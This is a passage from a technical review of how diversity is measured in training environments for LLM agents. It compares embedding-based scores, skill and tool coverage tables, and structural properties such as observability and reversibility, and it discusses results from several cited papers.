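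Other papers use embeddings to show that a finished set is varied. *EnvScaler* (2026) embeds the theme descriptions of 191 environments, plots them with t-SNE, and treats the spread of the points as a demonstration of diversity. t-SNE reduces embeddings to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbors together. The plot is weak evidence because it comes with no number to compare against another set, and t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between far-apart points. *CuES* (2025) uses similar plots to compare generated goals with the original ones, and also reports the cosine similarity between each generated goal and its closest original. This second measure is narrower and more useful, since it shows how much the generated goals differ from the originals. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers also cluster the seeds from which they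 generate games.

*NexForge* (2026) includes one of the more detailed audits. It covers 5,600 scenarios generated by four methods and reports no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.85; the highest was 0.837. However, the audit uses the same encoder as the filter that had already screened the scenarios. If the filter also used a threshold of 0.85, any set that passed it would have produced the same result.

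The audit's other figures are more informative because two reasonable measures disagree. Two methods, self-instruct and one that used a knowledge graph, produced 1,868 scenarios each. Self-instruct had the lower average similarity between pairs (0.278 against 0.314), so it looks more diverse. But its typical scenario was closer to its nearest neighbor (median similarity of 0.678 against 0.655), so it also looks more repetitive. The same reversal occurs between the two methods that produced 932 scenarios each, though the gaps are small. A set can be broad overall and still contain many close pairs, so a developer who reports only one figure could pick the more flattering one.

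Thresholds also don't carry over from one encoder to another. A cosine limit of 0.85 is strict for an encoder that gives most unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7, but loose for one that gives them 0.1. A threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer names the encoder and gives examples of pairs that fell just above and just below it.

### Evidence that a score predicts results

A diversity score can be judged by whether it responds correctly to known changes in a set, or by whether it predicts how well a model will do after training on the set. Su and colleagues tested the first. They built series of 10,000-item datasets that varied only in the number of categories, only in evenness, or only in how far apart the categories were, and checked whether each score put the datasets in the right order. On Wikipedia sentences, a score called Graph Entropy did best, with an average rank correlation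 of 0.88 with the true order (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. The log-determinant ordered simulated datasets perfectly by how far apart the categories were, but its correlation for the same property on real sentences was only 0.24. Mean pairwise distance did poorly enough that Su and colleagues recommend against using it.

The evidence for the second sense comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Yang and colleagues used various selection methods to build 53 datasets of 10,000 examples, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each, and correlated 11 existing diversity scores with performance. They then repeated this with 25 datasets on Qwen-2.5-7B. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 300 subsets from large pools of synthetic problems in mathematics and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence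 follows from another). They trained models on the subsets and tested the models on seven unseen benchmarks per subject.

| Score | Yang and colleagues, LLaMA | Yang and colleagues, Qwen | Jung and colleagues, mathematics | Jung and colleagues, inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Cosine distance between pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
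| Log-determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 | – | – |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Vendi score on gradients | – | – | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The figures from Yang and colleagues average Pearson and Spearman correlations, while those from Jung and colleagues are Spearman correlations for subsets of 100,000 examples, so small differences between the two papers don't mean much. Ordinary embedding scores do correlate with results, but the correlations are less stable than they appear in the LLaMA column. Nearly every score did worse on Qwen, where Yang and colleagues changed the encoder along with the model. The largest drop, from 0.77 to 0.08, was for facility location, which measures how well the selected examples represent the full pool.

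Yang and colleagues propose NovelSum, a score that gives more weight to an example's close neighbors than to distant ones. It also stretches distances in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar-looking examples. NovelSum performed very well on both models, but it depends on its settings. Removing the extra weight on close neighbors cut the correlation on LLaMA from 0.97 to 0.55.

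The gradient version of the Vendi score is perhaps the most relevant result for environments, because the formula stays the same and only the representation changes. For each example, Jung and colleagues computed the direction in which training on it would push the weights of a small language model, and compared these directions instead of text embeddings. The correlation for mathematics rose from 0.75 to 0.90 even though the small model was about a fourteenth the size of the encoder, so a better description of what an example teaches helped more than a bigger encoder.

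Jung and colleagues also found that diversity correlated more weakly with scores on test problems from the same sources as the training seeds, where the number of examples mattered more. A held-out test that closely resembles the training data could therefore understate the value of a varied training set and overstate how much a model learned from a narrow one.

Not every study found correlations this strong. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), the best measure of instruction variety was Self-BLEU, which counts word sequences that texts share, and its correlation with performance was only 0.42. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.85 for a log-determinant distance computed from gradients. The correlation is presumably negative because a smaller distance indicates a more diverse dataset.

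Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on agent environments. It would involve scoring many sets of environments with an embedding measure, training an agent by reinforcement learning on each set, and correlating the scores with performance on environments outside all of the sets. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the evaluation of environment diversity as under-researched. Part of the reason is probably that a correlation over 53 sets requires 53 training runs.

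The correlations found for instruction data may not carry over to environments. In those studies, the embedded text was the training data, or the main part of it. An agent learns from its interactions with an environment, and the environment's description is closer to a label than to training data. At least one set of experiments found that the similarity of environments' text did not explain how well training transferred between them.

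### How the scores go wrong

Rewording can raise a score without adding anything to learn. If a generator describes one refund desk in eight ways, and the encoder gives each pair of descriptions a similarity of 0.6, the Vendi score is 3.8. The whole example set gets only slightly more when scored by generator.

Jung and colleagues deliberately created an example of this problem. They generated one dataset of mathematics problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of people that steer the topic and phrasing), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The second dataset varied more in wording and topic but had fewer kinds of reasoning. In samples of 10,000 problems, it had the higher embedding Vendi score, 24.5 against 22.0, but models trained on it did much worse, with a relative performance of 38 against 55. The gradient version of the score ranked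 the two datasets correctly.

Boilerplate has the opposite effect. If every environment's text begins with the same tool instructions and safety notes, the embeddings move closer together. Suppose this raises every similarity in the example set to 0.9. The Vendi score is then 1.6, even if the environments differ in every way that matters to an agent. Removing the common text would raise the score, but someone checking for shared structure may want to count that text, so it seems best to report the score both with and without it.

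A more serious problem is that encoders can miss differences in an environment's rules. A one-word change in the code could turn "refund if approved" into "refund unless approved", but the embedding of a file with several hundred lines would hardly change. A change to the verifier, such as rewarding fast refunds instead of correct ones, might not appear in the task description at all. For anyone worried about proxy behavior, that change matters more than the difference between an airline and a library. Zhu and colleagues similarly object that embeddings of descriptions and code need not reflect the abilities an agent has to learn, and they build profiles of those abilities instead.

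Finally, a score becomes less reliable once a generator targets it. A pipeline that rewrites a scenario until its similarity falls below 0.85 will accept any rewrite that meets the threshold, and new names and settings are easier to produce than new rules. Yang and colleagues found that each score tended to favor datasets built by its own criterion. One of their selection methods, Repr Filter, resembles the environment pipelines in adding an example only if it is far enough from those already chosen. Compared with random selection in the LLaMA experiments, it raised the mean distance from 0.634 to 0.703 and the Vendi score by nearly 40%, but performance fell from 1.20 to 1.05. With Qwen, the same method improved performance from 0.87 to 1.35, so filtering by distance isn't always harmful. But a higher score after such filtering isn't independent evidence of diversity. Scoring the set with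 a different encoder or reading the closest remaining pairs would be a fairer check.

Even if most of these criticisms hold, there is still a good case for embedding scores. They need no training runs, and computing one for a thousand environments takes seconds. Language models repeat themselves when they generate scenarios in bulk, and finding the repeats among a thousand scenarios by hand would mean comparing about half a million pairs. An embedding filter catches many of them, including reworded copies that an exact text match would miss. The exact rule for removing duplicates may not matter much. He et al. tried five other ways of removing duplicate tasks, some without embeddings, and their estimate of how quickly performance improves with more tasks hardly changed (the exponent stayed between 0.238 and 0.261).

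That argument is convincing for using embeddings to remove duplicates, but weaker for using them to show that a set is varied. Nearly identical descriptions are a good reason to check whether the environments behind them are duplicates, but even a thousand descriptions that are far apart could come from the same few programs.

### Variety in the attempts

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "diversity" for how much an agent's attempts at one task differ. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with some of the same formulas. It describes each attempt with a few numbers that record, for example, which locations the agent visited, and computes the mean pairwise distance or the log-determinant over a group of attempts.

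Fu and colleagues then reward the agent for variety. Each attempt gets credit for its own distance from the others in its group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and would cancel a bonus that every attempt shared. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, this raised the diversity of locations among successful attempts from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. In a separate test on tasks with known alternative solutions, they report that rewarding variety raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points when something in the environment was disrupted.

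The training environments stayed the same throughout, but an estimate of their diversity based on trajectory embeddings would have risen by about 50% because the agent changed. Trajectories can also understate diversity. An agent that starts every episode by listing all the records will produce similar trajectories in environments with quite different rules, and any rules it never encounters won't be reflected in them. A developer who embeds trajectories to compare environments should therefore use the same agents in all of them, preferably several with different habits, and run the same number of attempts in each.

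## Counting the skills and tools a set exercises

To count skills, a developer lists them, such as "look up a record" and "edit a file", and then marks which environments exercise each one. Readers can inspect and dispute this list more easily than an embedding score. The count still depends on how finely the list divides the work and on who does the marking.

### From a list to a table

Suppose the developer of the four invented service desks expands each one from four tools to ten. The retail desk now has four lookup tools (find customer, find order, list orders and check stock) and two tools each for creating, changing and cancelling records. The airline, bank and library desks have matching tools under other names, such as `cancel_booking` and `cancel_loan`. The developer could truthfully report forty tools, but they perform only four operations.

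For the whole example set, the developer writes a list of ten skills and enters a 1 wherever an environment exercises one.

| Environment | Look up record | Create record | Change record | Cancel record | Compare options | Edit files | Run programs | Plan moves | Ask for missing details | Combine two systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the four service desks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
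| Web shop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bug repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $B_{es}$ be the entry for environment $e$ and skill $s$, and let $m$ be the number of skills on the list. Coverage is the share of skills that at least one environment exercises:

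$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s} \max_e B_{es}$$

Here it is 8/10, or 80%. Coverage gives the same credit to a skill with five environments as to a skill with one, so it helps to report the entropy of use as well:

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log p_s$$

where $p_s$ is skill $s$'s share of all the 1s in the table. Its exponential is an effective number of skills, by the same reasoning as for the Vendi score. The eight rows contain 24 ones, which gives an effective number of 6.9.

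A log of actual tool calls is a better basis for the shares, if the developer has one. If an agent calls all forty service-desk tools equally often, the effective number is 40 when the developer counts names and 3.8 when the developer counts operations.

Most real tasks need several skills together, so the third measure is the share of skill pairs that occur together in at least one environment. Ten skills make 45 pairs. The service desks cover six of them, the web shop adds two and the repair tasks add one, so pair coverage is 9/45, or 20%. This figure can overstate how many skills are used together, because two skills can occur in the same environment but never in the same task. If each service-desk task involves a lookup and one other operation, no task combines creating with cancelling, and pair coverage by task is 6/45, or 13%.

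A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because the denominator includes pairs that no sensible task would combine. But it shows how much a claim about individual skills leaves out. The library desk and the retail desk have identical rows in the table, so a held-out test on the library desk involves no new skills or pairs.

### Tools offered, called and needed

A tool count can refer to the tools an environment offers, the ones an agent calls, or the ones a task can't be solved without. Suppose a customer at the retail desk wants to cancel an order for a kettle. The desk offers ten tools. The agent calls four of them to find the customer, list the orders, make an unnecessary stock check and cancel the order. Only the cancellation tool is strictly needed, because either "find order" or "list orders" would supply the order number. But the task still requires a lookup, so it needs two operations,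 finding the order number and canceling the order. Counting needed operations is usually more informative here, since tools can substitute for one another.

Agents can call far fewer tools than they are offered. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training tasks from 373 real tools for searching and processing data in fields such as finance and medicine. Each task offered the agent between 15 and 50 tools, and the recorded attempts used 3.26 different ones on average.

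*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a set from Apple where the number of tools offered is ambiguous. A language model wrote 64 simulated apps with 10,472 functions. The agent starts with a few general tools for listing the apps, listing an app's functions and reading their documentation, so one could count either those few tools or the thousands of functions. The agent acts by writing Python, and one block of code can call several functions, so an accurate count of calls requires a log of what ran, not just the number of turns.

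A developer can test whether a task needs a tool by removing the tool, running a capable model several times, and checking whether the model still succeeds. Listing the tool calls in a reference solution takes less work but can give the wrong answer. Each of Apple's tasks comes with a program that solves it, and that program can read identifiers directly from the database. An agent has to look them up, so the program's calls could leave out lookups that every agent must make.

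### How environment generators keep count

*EnvScaler* splits its tools by whether they change the environment's state. Its 191 environments have an average of 10.44 tools that query the state and 8.14 that change it, or about 3,500 tools in total, 44% of which can alter a record. In the Apple set, the share is 60% (6,266 functions write and 4,206 only read). This split is easy to compute and is a useful guide to what an agent can practice. For example, the tools in *DIVE* either retrieve or process information, and its training environments keep no state. Its 373 tools cover only one of the four service-desk operations, looking things up.

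According to Li and colleagues, AgentScaler treats every function call as a read or a write on a database. This is a convenient way to generate combinations of tools systematically, but it gives a list of only two skills, and a single service-desk environment would exercise both.

Szot and colleagues divide their apps equally among eight categories, from shopping to fitness. They also list each app's "functionalities", which are short descriptions of what its functions are for, such as starting a return. The median app has 144 functions but only 81 functionalities, so counting function names gives a much higher figure than counting purposes. The median task uses two functionalities, so in an app with 81 it covers one of 3,240 possible pairs. No training task involves more than one app, so the set covers no pairs across apps. Even so, Szot and colleagues report that agents trained on it generalize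 to tasks that span several apps, which is some evidence that an agent doesn't have to practice every combination.

Chen and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts of tool use, comparing 48,000 attempts at their own tasks with 48,000 attempts at research questions where the agent could only search and browse.

| Count | Search and browse | *DIVE* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tools covered | 2 | 373 |
| Different sets of tools offered | 1 | 46,398 |
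| Different sequences of calls | 1,231 | 25,084 |
| Different call graphs | 19,442 | 39,810 |
| Classes of retrieval and processing structure | 65 | 153 |
| Different tools called per task | 1.71 | 3.26 |

Depending on the row, the *DIVE* set is about twice or about 46,000 times as varied as the other. The largest figure is probably the least informative, because a random draw of 15 to 50 tools from a large pool almost never repeats. There is a similar problem with counting call graphs, which record which results the agent used in which later steps. Even two tools produced 19,442 different graphs, so small variations must count as new ones. The structural classes group similar graphs together and seem a better summary.

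Chen and colleagues also tested whether the number of toolsets matters by itself. Starting from finance tasks, they enlarged the training set either by adding new selections of the same finance tools or by also adding tools from other fields. The number of different toolsets grew at a similar rate in both cases, but gains on outside benchmarks leveled off sooner with only finance tools. This suggests that adding new kinds of tools improves generalization more than recombining the same ones.

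Other generators use a dependency graph to record which tools can follow one another, with arrows running from each tool to those that rely on it. At the retail desk, an arrow runs from "list orders" to "cancel order", because the second tool needs an order number that the first returns. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model examine each pair of tools and draw an arrow for any of three reasons: one tool's output is the other's input, one action must logically come first (an applicant has to upload a résumé before submitting an application), or both tools use the same database table. The pipeline then generates a chain of calls from the graph, fills a database so that the chain runs, and writes a task that the chain solves.

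*EnvFactory* (2026) builds its graph by matching tools by meaning and having a language model refine the result. When sampling a sequence, it first looks for tools that can supply any missing inputs. *ToolSpace* (2026) objects that in existing pipelines the choice of environment fixes which tools can be combined before anyone writes a task, so it recovers the combinations from executions instead. A graph based on meanings may include chains that fail when run, while one based on executions leaves out any combination that nobody tried.

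A dependency graph also gives pair coverage a better denominator because it excludes pairs that could never occur together. A developer can report the share of the graph's arrows that the training tasks use. But a task made from one chain may have other solutions. *EnvScaler* avoids building tasks from tool sequences partly for this reason, and its verifiers check the final state rather than the steps taken to reach it. When a task has several solutions, the agent may not use the arrows in the reference solution, and only its attempts show which arrows it practiced.

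### Choosing environments by ability

Counting tool names doesn't help much for games and puzzles, where the only action may be a move on a board. Zhu and colleagues instead derive a list of abilities from what agents do. They studied 200 environments that show the agent images, such as Frozen Lake (cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole), Mini Sudoku and two-player Texas Hold'em. Some of the environments need a single answer, and others take many turns.

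For each environment, the researchers collected 40 trajectories by having two models attempt each of five instances four times. The models were Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images, and the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. They used both models to capture failures as well as successful strategies. GPT-5 then divided each trajectory into "atomic abilities" such as "identifying the target position". The researchers checked the output by hand and removed labels that were too broad, such as "perception".

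GPT-5 also merged labels with the same meaning. Zhu and colleagues dropped abilities with a frequency below 10%, and GPT-5 sorted the rest into core abilities, which are essential to the task, and soft ones, such as formatting the answer. An environment's profile, $P_e$, contains its abilities, the transitions between them, and the frequency of each. The 200 environments yielded 72 core abilities.

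The selection method starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment with the highest gain:

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \lambda_1 \text{New}(e,S) - \lambda_2 \text{Redundancy}(e,S) - \lambda_3 \text{Conflict}(e,S)$$

The new coverage is the total weight of the abilities that $e$ would add:

$$\text{New}(e,S) = \sum_{a \in C(e) \setminus C(S)} w_a$$

Here $C(e)$ is the set of abilities in environment $e$, $C(S)$ is the set already covered, and core abilities have higher weights $w_a$ than soft ones. Redundancy is the similarity between $e$ and the closest environment already chosen:

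$$\text{Redundancy}(e,S) = \max_{e' \in S} \text{sim}(P_e, P_{e'})$$

This similarity uses embeddings of the abilities and transitions, not of the environment's description. Soft abilities and transitions have a weight of 0.3 times their frequency, so that two unrelated games don't look alike just because both require a formatted answer.

The last term compares gradients ($g_e$), the directions in which training on each environment would push the model's weights. If two gradients point in opposing directions, their cosine is negative, and an update that helps in one environment tends to hurt in the other:

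$$\text{Conflict}(e,S) = \max_{e' \in S} \max\big(0, -\cos(g_e, g_{e'})\big)$$

Zhu and colleagues set all three $\lambda$ values to 1 and stopped once the chosen set covered every core ability, which took 30 environments.

Suppose we apply the same procedure to the example set, with every skill given weight 1, similarity measured as the number of shared skills divided by the number found in either environment, and no conflict. The procedure picks the retail desk first, with a gain of 4. Bug repair then adds two skills and the grid puzzle adds one. The web shop adds only "compare options" and shares two of its and the retail desk's five combined skills, so its gain is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. These four environments cover all eight skills, and each of the remaining four would have a gain of −1, so the procedure discards them as copies. One of them, the bank desk, has a rule about balances that the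 retail desk lacks, but it is still discarded because the skill list doesn't include that rule.

### Results for the selected environments

Before training, Zhu and colleagues randomly held out 30 of the 200 environments for testing. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO, using 7,680 training samples for every set. The random baseline drew equally from the categories that the environments' creators assigned. Two other baselines picked environments whose descriptions or code had embeddings as far apart as possible. The table shows held-out scores in percent (success rate for single-turn environments, normalized return for multi-turn ones).

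| Training set | Environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Full pool | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| Random, balanced by category | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| Description embeddings | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | – | – |
| Code embeddings | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | – | – |
| Selection without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | – | – |
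| Selection without the redundancy term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Full selection method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The full method did best in every column. The environments it chose also helped a model from another family, although a different model's attempts and gradients had guided the choice. InternVL3-8B scored 18.3 and 11.8 after training on the same 30 environments, compared with 13.4 and 8.4 after training on the random set.

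The comparison with the full pool is harder to interpret because the two sets also differed in training samples per environment. With a fixed budget, each selected environment got 256 samples and each environment in the full pool got about 45. When Zhu and colleagues gave every environment 256 samples, the 4B model trained on the full pool scored 20.5 on single-turn environments, half a point below the selected set. That gap is smaller than the sampling error alone, which is nearly a point with 2,000 test instances. On multi-turn environments, the model trained on the full pool still scored lower (9.8 against 12.2), although it now had 5.7 times as much training data as the selected set.

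The list of abilities also doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. Without the conflict term, the method still aims for full coverage and avoids redundancy, but it did about as well as random selection and worse than code embeddings. The gradients seem to account for much of the improvement, particularly in multi-turn environments. Zhu and colleagues conclude that surface representations such as code are insufficient, but their method had gradient information that the embedding baselines lacked. A fairer comparison would add the same conflict term to selection by code.

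The held-out test also has some leakage, because the 72 core abilities came from profiles of all 200 environments, including the 30 that Zhu and colleagues later used for testing. The set was therefore selected to cover abilities found partly in the test environments. The leakage is mild because nobody trained on those environments, but a stricter design would build the list of abilities from the other 170.

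Zhu and colleagues also changed the order of training. They first gave the model extra text, such as a description of the image and the rules, then gradually withdrew it while making the puzzles larger at each stage. With the same 30 environments and the same number of samples, the 4B model's held-out scores rose from 21.0 to 22.1 and from 12.2 to 16.8. The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 143.2% over the untrained models, combines the effects of this curriculum and the selection method, and includes scores on the training environments. On held-out environments alone, the relative gains are 68.5% for the 4B model and 73.7% for the 8B model. Scores on three general image benchmarks hardly changed, so the benefit was mostly limited to similar environments.

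### Larger pools and mixed training

Zhu and colleagues started this work because adding more types of environment had not steadily improved performance. With a fixed amount of training, scores rose and fell as they enlarged the training set. They then repeated the experiment with 256 samples for each environment, so that larger sets also got more training. The success rate on environments seen in training peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. On held-out environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

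Too little training on each environment can't fully explain this decline. But each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the decline could come from the particular environments added later rather than from the number of environments. The peak of 36.4% is also hard to reconcile with the lower scores in the table above, since the paper describes a single held-out set for all its experiments, so the shape of the curve is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

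In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues made text versions of six image puzzles, including a Sudoku and a matrix rotation. In each format, they trained one model per puzzle and one model on all six. With text, the separate models averaged 70.4 and the mixed model averaged 69.5, a relative drop of 1.3%. With images, the average fell from 48.4 to 43.2, a relative drop of 10.7%.

The Sudoku accounts for almost half of the larger drop, since its score fell by 13.8 points while no other puzzle lost more than 5.8. The mixed model had the same total training budget as each separate model, so it got about a sixth of the practice on each puzzle. That was true of both versions, so it explains why images did worse only if puzzles with images need more practice. Mixing lowered scores compared with specialized training, but even with images the mixed model scored about twice the untrained model's average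 of 22.1.

The gradients followed the same pattern. The cosines between gradients for pairs of image puzzles were more extreme than for the text versions, and several were strongly negative. Zhu and colleagues also published transfer matrices, which show how training on each puzzle changed the scores on the others. Training on matrix rotation with images raised the score on reading a matrix in a spiral by 27.0 points, while training on the spiral puzzle itself raised it by 24.7. Training on a tic-tac-toe puzzle lowered the scores on four of the other five puzzles, though by less than three points each.

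These experiments used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, trained briefly on games and puzzles with images. A larger model that reads text and uses ordinary software tools may have much less trouble with mixed training, as the 1.3% drop for text suggests. The experiments are good evidence that a larger pool can do worse than a smaller one, but weak evidence of how often this happens when developers train large text agents.

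### Errors in the labels

The labels depend on who assigns them. Someone could reasonably count reading a file in the bug repair task as looking up a record. Both repair tasks would then gain a skill, and pair coverage in the example set would rise from 9 to 11 of the 45 pairs. The results also depend on how finely the skills are divided. Merging creating, changing and cancelling into one skill called "write" would lower coverage from 80% to 75% and pair coverage from 20% to 14% without changing any environment.

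A straightforward check is to have a second model, preferably from another developer, label the environments without seeing the first set of labels. The raw agreement rate can be flattering because most cells in the table are zeros. Suppose each model marks 24 of the 80 cells and they have 18 marks in common. They agree on 68 cells, or 85%, but two models marking 24 cells at random would agree on about 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

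$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.64$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The developer should then recompute coverage from each set of labels. In the example set, "compare options" and "plan moves" each depend on a single environment, so one changed label could lower coverage by ten percentage points.

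A second labeler is especially useful when one model has had several roles. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 split the trajectories, merged the labels and decided which abilities were core. In *DIVE*, Claude-4-Sonnet generated the tasks and inferred the call graphs that Chen and colleagues used to measure variety. Transfer results can provide another check without a labeler. If two environments have nearly identical profiles, training on one should usually help with the other, as it did for the two matrix puzzles.

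Coverage also doesn't measure depth. A skill gets full credit even if it occurs in only one task out of 800, or if the agent fails every time it attempts it. Since GRPO learns only from mixed results, it makes sense to count a skill only when attempts at its tasks include both successes and failures. It also makes sense to count after the final filtering, because a skill that was common in the original pool could be rare in the tasks that remain. Chen and colleagues, for instance, kept only 3,200 of 38,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, choosing those that the model solved between one and five times in eight attempts.

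Counting skills also misses the sequence in which an agent uses them. An agent that mistakenly cancels a customer's order before looking it up uses the same two skills as one that looks it up first. Counting ordered pairs of skills in logs of successful attempts fixes this. Zhu and colleagues' profiles include these transitions, but their stopping rule required only that each ability be covered. Covering all 2,556 unordered pairs of 72 abilities with 30 environments would require at least 14 core abilities in each environment.

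A labeler can also mark a skill that the agent never needs. In the shop that always lists the right order first, for example, a labeler will probably mark "identify the customer's order". To test for this, the developer can write a simple script that skips the skill and measure its reward.

Skills that nobody named are the hardest to check, and *EnvScaler* probably provides an example. After supervised fine-tuning on its environments, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 28.88 to 37.00 on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, but its score went from 33.5 to 33.0 on the part where a necessary tool is missing and the agent has to turn to the user. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which no example had a tool missing. A list of the tools present would not reveal that gap. This explanation is uncertain because a 4-billion-parameter model gained four points on the same part.

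Frequency filters can also remove skills. In the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. A 10% cutoff like the one Zhu and colleagues used could remove a skill that rare, and the rare cases may be the most important ones for anyone studying proxy behavior. Developers can list rare skills separately and let labelers use an "other" category for anything that doesn't fit. They can also write the skills list from half of the environments and count how many skills in the other half are missing from it.

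## Measuring differences in rules, states and feedback

A list of skills describes what an agent does, and it did not include the bank desk's rule about balances. A structural description covers how the environment responds: which parts of the state the agent can see, when it gets a reward, how long a task takes, and whether the agent can undo a mistake.

Two environments can share a topic but differ in their rules, states and feedback. In one shop, an agent might cancel an order with a single call and restore it with another. In a second shop, cancellation might be final, take effect overnight and earn a reward only then. The one-line description "customer service for a retailer" would fit both. The retail and library desks, by contrast, have different topics but the same rules.

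*AgentMercury* (2026), which describes a generator of business environments, gives some evidence that comparing tasks by wording can miss this kind of variety. Tasks grouped clearly by domain when plotted by the tools available to the agent, but not when plotted by wording. The agent's training set contained 3,200 tasks from 2,313 environments, but those environments used only 137 different state tables and 93 combinations of services. With an average of about 25 environments per combination, the number of combinations is probably a better guide to structural variety than the number of environments.

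### Five properties and how to measure them

A developer can estimate most structural properties by reading the code or by watching a base policy, meaning the model before training.

| Property | From the code | From a base policy's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Parts of the state that no observation returns | Rise in score when the agent sees the full state |
| Reward timing | Steps that can produce a reward | Share of steps with a reward, and the delay before it |
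| Horizon | Calls in the shortest known solution | Length of successful attempts |
| Reversibility | Actions that no other action undoes | How often the agent gets back to an earlier state |
| Randomness | Random draws and simulated failures | Spread of results when the agent repeats an action from the same saved state |

Reading the code takes less work, but it can turn up differences that don't matter. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, points out that a hidden part of the state may not affect the reward, or may be redundant given what the agent already sees. It tests for this by comparing policies with and without memory. A yes-or-no label can also fail to separate environments, as it does for the 46 graphical-interface and research environments in the survey by Li and colleagues.

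*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) defines a number that can replace the label, the observability gap:

$$\text{Gap} = J(f, \pi, \mathcal{M}) - J(f, \pi, \mathcal{P})$$

Here $J$ is the average return of an agent with memory $f$ and policy $\pi$, $\mathcal{M}$ is a version of the environment with the full state visible, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the partially observable version. If an agent solves 60% of retail-desk tasks normally and 75% with the relevant database records in its prompt, the gap is 15 percentage points. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a similar gap to choose environments where better memory should help. A small gap is harder to interpret with a language model, because a prompt full of records can also cause errors that cancel out the benefit.

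*MDP Playground* (2019) separates reward delay, reward density, and the length of the action sequence that earns a reward. If a reward requires $n$ particular actions and arrives $d$ steps later, the agent may need its last $n+d$ observations and actions to choose well. All eight environments in the example set give one reward at the end, so they do not vary in reward density. Adding rewards for intermediate steps might not change this, since a trainer that uses one number per attempt would add them together. It therefore makes sense to record both the reward that the environment produces and the reward that the trainer uses.

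*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a way to estimate reversibility from the order of states. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, it computes

$$\psi(s', s) = \frac{\text{expected pairs with } s' \text{ after } s}{\text{expected pairs of } s \text{ and } s' \text{ in either order}}$$

A value of $\psi$ near 1 suggests that the agent can't get back from $s'$ to $s$, while a value near 0.5 suggests that it can. Suppose an order is active, then cancelled, and stays cancelled. Every pair has "cancelled" after "active", so $\psi$ is 1. If the agent then restores the order, the sequence is active, cancelled, active, and $\psi$ is 0.5. But $\psi$ would also be 1 if the agent never tried the restore tool, so the estimate depends on the policy. A developer should check the code for an undo action before calling a step irreversible.

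People can label irreversible states by hand without checking every step. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) notes that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a labeler only has to find the first. They can do this with a binary search, which takes about six checks for a 50-step attempt.

Other measures summarize a whole environment. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposes measuring the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its reward, which is high when the choice of policy strongly affects the score. A variant tracked the difficulty of standard benchmarks better than the alternatives in the paper. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) categorizes the many formulas for the distance between two environments. Most are meant to predict when training on one task will help with another.

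In the example set, the four service desks have the same profile on all five properties. If the other four environments each have a unique profile, the set has five profiles and an effective number of four. The earlier count of rule sets was six because it included the bank's rule about balances. None of the five properties covers that rule, so a structural profile, like a skills list, can miss a difference in the rules.

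### AutoEnv's three layers

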